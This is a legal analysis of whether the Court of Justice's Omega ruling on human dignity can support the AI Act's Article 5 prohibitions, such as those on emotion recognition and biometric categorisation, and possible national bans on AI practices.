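The legislature put most of the burden on companies because it is difficult to control every user. "We are going against the technology itself," the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky told Euronews (2026). In April, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had warned that a ban in Article 5 could go further than its aim required, especially for open-source AI. The organisation wanted to exempt providers with adequate safeguards and, in general, depictions of people who do not exist. For adult material, the final text largely meets both requests.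 In late November, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper enforcement framework, The Brussels Times reported.

### How well the dignity reasoning holds up

García Majado, Teo and Orwat have each criticised the use of dignity in AI law. García Majado finds the scope of the bans inconsistent, because emotion recognition is unlawful at work but not in policing or migration. The objection is serious because the legislature justified the ban by the weak position of employees and students, yet a suspect in a police interview or an asylum seeker at the border is usually in a weaker one. The software is also no more reliable when police use it. The ban on live biometric identification has a similar gap, because it covers only publicly accessible spaces, which do not include border control areas.

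The best reply is that the law can protect people without a complete ban. Emotion recognition outside work and education counts as high-risk under the Act, so providers and deployers must meet requirements such as human oversight. The bans on manipulation and exploitation, and data protection law, may also apply. A complete ban would stop useful applications along with harmful ones. The European Commission also reads Article 5 narrowly, partly because breaches carry the highest fines. The legislature was similarly cautious in 2026, when it called the new bans "closely tailored" and left providers free to develop the underlying technical capabilities.

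This reply explains why the legislature did not ban emotion recognition everywhere, but not why it chose to ban it in work and education. If dignity were the only reason, police interviews would have been at least as strong a candidate for a ban. The choice makes more sense if the legislature weighed several considerations, including how useful the technology might be to the authorities. Legislatures are entitled to do this, but they cannot then claim that dignity required the result.

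Teo finds the role of dignity unclear, and the guidelines support this view, since the Commission describes dignity both as a right in its own Article of the Charter and as the basis of all fundamental rights. The Commission does not mention dignity in connection with the bans on face scraping and live identification. This omission matters mainly if dignity is a separate right, because if dignity is the basis of all fundamental rights, it also supports those bans through the right to privacy. The Court of Justice used dignity in both ways in the Hungarian case, so the ambiguity is not limited to AI law.

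Orwat objects that there are no criteria for deciding when an AI system violates dignity. The Commission's phrase about "mere tools" does not supply them, for the reasons that Hestermeyer gave against the object formula. Yet a company or an authority that applies Article 5 rarely needs such criteria. To prohibit a biometric categorisation system, for example, an authority must establish five things:

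- Somebody has placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it.
- It is a biometric categorisation system as the Act defines the term.
- It categorises people individually.
- It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
- Its purpose is to deduce or infer one of the listed characteristics.

None of these requires a theory of dignity. In this respect, Article 5 gives businesses more certainty than the German police clause gave Omega. The company could not have looked up in advance whether "playing at killing" was forbidden.

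Criteria would still be useful where the Act's wording is unclear, because courts must interpret it in the light of the Charter. They would be even more useful when the legislature considers new bans. The 2026 additions did not test this, since hardly anyone would deny that a fake sexual image made without consent degrades the person in it. A proposal to ban emotion recognition in police interviews would be a harder case, because supporters could appeal to the dignity of the suspect and opponents to the dignity of crime victims.

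## Whether the ruling can justify AI bans

Omega only partly supports Article 5 of the AI Act, because the ruling concerned one state's own ban and Article 5 is an EU-wide law. A single state that wanted to go further than Article 5 would be in a position closer to Germany's in 2004. However, the AI Act would be an obstacle for that state, whereas Germany faced no comparable EU law on laser games.

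### Who relies on Omega

The ruling does not seem to have played a large part in the debate about AI. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) do cite it in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, a position paper arguing that the law should treat personal data as part of the person. The paper's glossary cites the ruling to support a definition of dignity as an interest weighty enough to justify strong constraints but still subject to ordinary legal review, which is a fair reading of Omega.

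The paper also proposes six "non-negotiable limits" on the use of data, such as a ban on fully automated decisions with serious consequences. These limits hold even if people consent. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues think online consent is unreliable because people depend on the service and cannot see what companies infer about them. The ban in Bonn also applied despite consent, but for a different reason. The laserdrome players knew exactly what they were agreeing to, so unreliable consent could not justify banning their game.

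Others start from dignity itself. *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), traces the bans on manipulation and exploitation to Article 1 of the Charter, in almost the same words as the European Commission. This is unsurprising, because lawyers can cite Article 1 directly now that the Charter is binding. An EU institution defending an EU law also has little use for Omega, a case about when a state may depart from a market freedom.

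The idea closest to the Bonn case comes from van der Sloot (2024), in *Regulating the Synthetic Society*, a book on humanoid robots, deepfakes, and augmented and virtual reality. Van der Sloot rejects the common view that technology is neutral. Somebody could kill with a potato peeler, but almost everyone uses it to peel vegetables because it was designed for that. A virtual world that awards points for murder or rape likewise has a purpose built into it. Van der Sloot then raises the possibility of moral limits on what people may do with avatars and with people who do not exist, noting that most legal systems forbid some conduct as immoral even if it harms nobody or everyone involved agrees.

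The German courts thought more or less the same about the laser game, but the argument is about morality in general. Van der Sloot cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg for the point about legal systems, though Feinberg largely opposed punishing harmless wrongdoing.

### A ban by the EU

Two principles from Omega also apply to Article 5: protecting human dignity is a legitimate aim in EU law, and protecting fundamental rights can justify a restriction on trade. Neither depends on which authority imposes the restriction.

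In Omega, the Court gave Germany discretion to ban the game and left every other state free to allow it. Article 5 gives states no such discretion, so a government that sees nothing wrong with social scoring must still enforce the ban. If anything, the Court's remark that states need not share one conception of how to protect a right is slightly at odds with a single rule for 27 countries.

Unlike a member state, the EU also needs a treaty power to legislate, and no treaty article gives it a general power to protect dignity. It adopted the AI Act mainly under Article 114 TFEU, which allows harmonisation for the internal market. For a few rules on police use of AI, such as those on live biometric identification, it relied on Article 16 TFEU, which concerns data protection.

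The EU may ban a product under its internal market power, even though that power is meant to help products circulate. Differing national rules on a product obstruct trade, and a ban throughout the EU removes the obstacle. The Court upheld an EU ban on oral tobacco on this basis in *Swedish Match* (C-210/03), decided two months after Omega. The power has limits, and in 2000 the Court annulled a directive on tobacco advertising that did too little for the market (C-376/98). For AI, the legislature noted in recital 3 of the AI Act that some states had already explored rules of their own. That is probably enough for the internal market power to apply, and once it does, the legislature may base the common rule on dignity.

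*Netherlands v Parliament and Council* (C-377/98, 9 October 2001) is in some ways a better precedent for Article 5 than Omega. An EU directive required states to grant patents for biotechnological inventions, including elements isolated from the human body, such as gene sequences. The Netherlands asked the Court to annul the directive, arguing in part that such patents reduced living human matter to a means to an end. The Court confirmed that it must ensure that EU legislation respects human dignity.

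But the Netherlands lost, because the judges found the directive's limits rigorous enough to protect dignity. The directive allowed no patents on the human body itself, the mere discovery of a gene, or processes for cloning human beings. So the EU may protect dignity through a law about the market, and the Court itself will review that law without asking what any national constitution requires.

The case also bears on claims that Article 5 is too lenient, such as a claim that the Act violates dignity by allowing emotion recognition in police interviews. The Dutch defeat suggests that the Court would look at the safeguards as a whole and would not readily order the legislature to adopt a ban.

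A company would attack from the other side and rely on its freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the Charter protects. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, the EU may limit such a right if it meets these conditions:

- The limit has a basis in law.
- It respects the essence of the right.
- It genuinely serves a recognised public interest or protects other people's rights.
- It is proportionate.

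Article 5 has a basis in law and leaves companies free to sell most AI, so the argument would be about proportionality. The Court usually gives the legislature wide discretion on this, and where a law involves difficult political and social choices, it generally finds the law disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate. In *Sky Österreich* (C-283/11, 2013), the Court held that public authorities may restrict business freedom in many ways. It upheld a rule that broadcasters with exclusive rights to an event had to let competitors show short extracts for no more than the cost of providing access.

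Most of Article 5 would probably survive such a review. The ban on biometric categorisation is easier to challenge than the others, because it applies even if the person consents and nobody suffers significant harm. Omega helps the EU defend this ban, because the Court accepted the Bonn ban despite the players' consent and without proof of harm.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 5 yet. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, found two pending cases in May that relied on the Act. Both concerned Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. Trstenjak (2026) lists one of them, *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), as the first request for a preliminary ruling on the Act. The two-month period for bringing a direct challenge to the original list of prohibited practices ended in 2024. A test of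 Article 5 would therefore probably begin with a company contesting a fine in a national court, which could ask the Court of Justice whether the prohibition is valid.

### A ban by one member state

A member state cannot simply repeat Germany's argument of 2004. Once the EU has fully harmonised a matter, the Court judges national rules by the EU law on that matter, and the state can no longer rely on the treaty's public policy exception. According to recital 1 of the AI Act, the Act prevents states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

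The Act does authorise some stricter national rules. Article 2(11) allows states to give workers better protection when employers use AI, and Article 5(5) allows them to restrict remote biometric identification more strictly than the Act does. Article 114 TFEU also allows narrow exceptions. A state may keep an existing law for reasons that include public policy and public morality, if the Commission approves. To introduce a new law, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, as well as a problem specific to that state, so dignity would not be enough.

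Suppose a state forbids shops to use AI to infer customers' emotions from their faces or voices. Article 5 bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers that the ban allows a supermarket to use cameras to detect customers who may be about to commit a robbery, if the cameras do not track employees and there are sufficient safeguards. The Act classifies emotion recognition in shops as high-risk and requires the shop to tell customers about it.

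It is uncertain whether this leaves room for a national ban. The legislature chose to regulate these systems without banning them, and a national ban undoes that choice. But there is a fairly good argument for allowing one. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers biometric systems only in so far as EU or national law permits their use. In recital 63, the legislature added that a high-risk classification does not make a system lawful under other rules, such as national law on systems that detect people's emotional state, provided that this law is compatible with EU law. A state might therefore be able to ban using the software in shops, but not selling it.

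Another possible route is Article 9(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets states add limits on the processing of biometric data. But the regulation counts data as biometric only if they can be used to identify a person, and a camera that only registers a smile may not produce such data.

If the Act allows the ban, the ban must still be compatible with the treaty, so the Omega test applies again. The ban restricts the freedom to provide services, because a company in another member state can no longer offer shops a service that is lawful at home. The state must therefore show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. It can point out that the EU also links emotion recognition to dignity. It can also argue that shoppers, unlike the players in Bonn, have usually not consented.

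Reading a customer's face to choose an advertisement is intrusive, though a much milder affront than simulated killing, and a customer can walk out more easily than an employee or a pupil. In 2004 no EU law contradicted the German view of the game, whereas here the provider would certainly argue that the legislature had considered emotion recognition and had left shops out of its ban.

The Court would not hold it against the state that its neighbours allow the software. The scope of the ban matters more. The Court accepted the Bonn order partly because it was narrow. A ban on secretly reading individual customers' emotions for commercial purposes would have a reasonable chance. A ban that also covered customers who switch the system on themselves would probably go too far, because the practice wrongs the customer, and the customer's consent largely removes that wrong. The Court might also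 ask why a licence would not be enough, an option van der Sloot mentions for deepfake technology and humanoid robots.

### A ban on a realistic killing game

A national ban on a realistic killing game with AI-driven opponents would raise fewer problems under the AI Act. The state would object to what players do in the game, and it could apply the same rule whether AI, a simple script or a human actor controlled the opponents. The Act arguably does not block a rule like this, because the rule restricts content rather than AI systems. A state that banned the game only because it used AI could not rely on this argument.

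If people play in a hall, as in Bonn, the legal test is the one in Omega. The facts are less favourable to the state, because the opponents, unlike those in the laserdrome, are not real people. This is true even in virtual reality, which brings the game closer to the one in Bonn by letting players move their own bodies through a life-size scene. The state would have to rely entirely on the weakest part of the German reasoning, the effect on the player's attitude.

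An online game from another member state falls under the E-Commerce Directive (2000/31), which generally allows only the provider's home state to regulate an online service. Article 3(4) lets other states intervene for reasons of public policy, including the protection of minors and "violations of human dignity concerning individual persons". The limit to "individual persons" makes it hard to use the Bonn reasoning, which was about the dignity of the human species, not that of any particular player.

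The state could still rely on public policy more generally, because the directive lists these grounds only as examples, or it could try to show a danger to minors. It would have to do so without discriminating. Hungary's law on content for minors, which also fell under this directive, did discriminate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026).

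Under the directive, the state must also first ask the provider's home state to act, and must notify that state and the Commission, except in urgent cases. It may then take measures only against "a given" service. In *Google Ireland* (C-376/22, 9 November 2023), the Court held that Austria could not use Article 3(4) to impose general rules on a whole category of platforms. A state can therefore use this exception to issue an order against one named game, much as Bonn did, but not to pass a statute against all such games from other member states.

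### How good the analogy is

The most persuasive argument for applying Omega to AI is that the Court accepted a ban on a laser game that had no identifiable victim. Many AI practices are easier to condemn. When a system classifies people by presumed religion, those people are identifiable and usually have not consented. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) gives another example, comprehensive personality profiles or "super scores" that imply total surveillance. If dignity could justify banning the game, it should be able to justify banning practices like these.

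The Omega ruling is a convincing basis for treating the protection of human dignity as a legitimate aim of an AI ban. It does not show that a particular AI practice violates dignity, because the Court relied on the German courts' finding that the laser game did. When the EU bans a practice, no national court has made such a finding, so the EU has to defend its own finding.

The most serious objection is that the Court approved a narrow order, whereas Article 5 is a general rule. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal commentary, describes the EU's approach as an irrebuttable presumption that the listed practices, as the Act defines them, have no legally beneficial use in Europe at present. A provider whose system meets the definition therefore cannot avoid the ban by proving that the system is harmless.

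The objection has some force against the bans that do not require harm, because a general rule will inevitably cover a few cases that its reasons do not fit. But the German court had held that the legislature must take over once a new trade becomes widespread. AI is far more widespread than laserdromes were, so leaving it to individual orders by local authorities would make little sense. The bans should therefore be judged by how carefully the legislature drafted each one, and Omega offers little guidance on that.

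Consent makes Omega harder to use in support of AI bans. Where people have not agreed to a practice, privacy and discrimination law usually give a good reason to forbid it, and Omega adds little. The ruling adds most where adults want the product and nobody else is involved, as with a violent game full of artificial characters, but a ban is also hardest to defend in those cases. In 2004 the Court could leave the question of consent to German law, and a German who wanted to play could still travel to Britain, whereas an EU-wide ban would leave no member state in which to play.
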